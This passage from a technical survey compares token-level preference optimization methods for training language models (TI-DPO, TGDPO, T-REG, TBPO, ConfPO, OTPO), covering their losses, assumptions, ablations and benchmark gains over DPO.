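For a response of $T$ tokens, the curve peaks in the middle, at $\mu=(T-1)/2$, with width $\sigma=T/4$. The researchers added the curve because language models tend to neglect the middle of long texts and because gradients are noisy. A second loss term, the triplet loss, pulls a newly generated response towards the chosen one and away from the rejected one.

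$I_t$ does not depend on which response people preferred. It measures influence on the next predicted token, and after "commanded it." that prediction has little to do with the year. The bell curve does not depend on content. In the 17-token Apollo original, it peaks at "everyone", and its values at "1968" and "Apollo" are about 78% and 17% of that peak.

Yang and colleagues also prove that their weighting makes the estimated difference in reward less noisy. The proof assumes that unimportant tokens contribute only random noise and that the method has given them small weights, so it takes for granted that attribution finds the right tokens. Averaged over three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks, TI-DPO scored 62.3 and DPO scored 57.7. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method without token weights, scored 62.1 and did better on mathematics.

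### Token rewards from preferences the model has already learned

If DPO learns token rewards implicitly, those rewards can guide training. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2025) replaces the constant $\beta$ in the DPO loss with $\beta f(\hat r_t)$, where $\hat r_t$ is a token's reward and $f$ is any positive function. Each token can then move a different distance from the reference model. In practice, the method takes $\hat r_t$ from the log-ratios that DPO induces, so it needs no new annotation.

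Weighting tokens unequally breaks the usual derivation of DPO, and Zhu and colleagues try to repair it. They split the RLHF objective into one problem per token and show that the separate optima together form an upper bound on the original optimum. To solve the token problems, they assume that the text before each token comes from the dataset and not from the model in training. The resulting loss is therefore derived from a relaxed version of the RLHF problem.

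The paper reports gains of up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The abstract describes these as gains over DPO, while the introduction describes them as gains over the best competing method, which would be a stronger result. Either way, the improvement suggests that one pass of DPO doesn't make full use of the credit assignment it learns. However, reusing the rewards can only reinforce what DPO has found, including its mistakes.

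*T-REG* (2024) runs the model several times with contrasting prompts for revising a response, and uses the differences between its predictions as a reward for each token. This resembles RLMEC's rewriting model, but needs neither a separate editor nor a known correct solution. The rewards are used in a term added to DPO that works like supervised fine-tuning on the high-reward tokens. In the paper's experiments, these self-generated rewards did as well as rewards taken from DPO, or better, so DPO's implicit credit assignment may not be the best that a model can produce without help.

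### Preferences between next tokens

The methods above put weights into a comparison of whole responses. Token-level Bregman preference optimization (TBPO), which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, developed, applies the Bradley–Terry model to single tokens. At each position $t$, it assumes that the next token of the chosen response beats the next token of the rejected one with probability

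$$\sigma\bigl(S(x,y^w_{<t},y^w_t)-S(x,y^l_{<t},y^l_t)\bigr)$$

where $S$ scores a token by the reward to expect after writing it. The two tokens follow different text, so a correction term adjusts for the possibility that one response was already ahead. The loss is the average over positions, up to the length of the shorter response.

Pairing tokens by position causes the same problem with insertions as defining changed tokens by position. In the Apollo pair, TBPO compares "on" with "in", a true token-level preference in a shared context. It then compares "20" with "July", "July" with "1968" and "1969" with a comma. The correction term accounts for the different contexts but cannot pair "1969" with "1968".

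The loss also makes an assumption that fits minimal edits badly. It assumes that the probability of one response being better than the other is the product of the probabilities at all positions, and identical tokens in identical contexts each contribute a factor of 0.5. The shared opening "Apollo 11 landed" would alone limit the probability that the revision is better to 12.5%. This does no direct harm in training, because the loss at those positions is constant and so has no gradient. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that token-by-token comparison can favour choices that look good locally but make the whole response worse, and they designed the correction term partly to prevent this.

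With Llama 3 8B, TBPO averaged 70.5 over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 66.2 for DPO and 67.9 for the best competing method. About half of the gain over DPO came from the ARC science questions and GSM8K. With Mistral 7B, TBPO averaged 61.0, compared with 59.3 for DPO and 59.7 for the best competing method.

### How much the choice of tokens adds

A gain over DPO can come from changes other than token weights. Three of the studies also ran their method with equal weights on all tokens, which gives a cleaner test of whether the weights help. The TI-DPO figures below are averages over six benchmark categories for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the others are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

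| Method and model | Equal weights | Inferred weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO with SimPO's loss, Mistral-7B | 27.1 | 28.9 | 1.8 |
| ConfPO with SimPO's loss, Llama-3-8B | 27.0 | 28.3 | 1.3 |
| OTPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 52.6 | 53.4 | 0.8 |
| TI-DPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 56.6 | 60.7 | 4.1 |

About 85% of OTPO's gain over DPO remained when all tokens within a response had the same weight and the two responses had equal total weight. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting for length. A correction and its original usually differ less in length than two independent answers do, so OTPO would gain less from such pairs.

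ConfPO's results depend on which tokens it selects. Selecting the same number of tokens at random gave 23.3 and 24.0, well below SimPO on the full text. Dropping half the tokens is harmful unless the method keeps the right half, and selecting low-probability tokens works much better than selecting at random.

TI-DPO has the largest difference, but more than half of it comes from the bell curve. Gradient attribution alone averaged 58.5, 1.9 points above equal weights, and the curve added another 2.2. Random weights averaged 55.2. The study reports no error margins, but if the pattern is real, the curve, which depends only on a token's position, helped at least as much as gradient attribution, which depends on the text.

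### Important tokens and faulty tokens

An edit marks words that somebody objected to, while an inferred weight measures a property that often accompanies preference-relevant words. The two sometimes coincide. In one *ConfPO* example, the task is to sort five numbers in descending order and name the first. The rejected answer starts its list with 22 instead of 99 and gives 1 as the final answer. The paper's rule selects the first digit of "22" and the final "1", where the answer went wrong, and skips the second digit of "22", which follows almost automatically from the first.

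Edit-based and confidence-based selection pick different tokens when the model is confidently wrong, as with "1968". A model that has learned a common misconception gives the false statement a high probability, so confidence-based selection tends to leave it out. In the autism therapy data, edit weights did better than both ConfPO and OTPO.

Those therapy pairs suited edit weights because an editor had written one response in each pair to differ from the other in the one respect that mattered. In most preference data, the two responses come from different models or separate attempts, so aligning their text would mark most of it as edited. Methods based on confidence, matching or attribution still work on such data.

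With inferred weights, the whole-response label also still determines which response's tokens are favored. If an annotator picked the worse response, ConfPO or TI-DPO will concentrate the mistaken update on the tokens it weights most heavily. This doesn't necessarily make label noise more harmful than under DPO, and Yang and colleagues report that TI-DPO kept its lead over DPO as they added noise. But token weights can't fix a wrong label, while a correction usually provides the right one.

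Edits are likely to do better when faults are short, rare and identifiable, such as a wrong date or a missing security check, and when the model gives them high probability. Inferred weights are more practical for large collections of ordinary comparisons, and for qualities such as tone or organisation that don't depend on any single token.

The two signals can also work together, as in FIGA, which filters its edit labels by the model's confidence.
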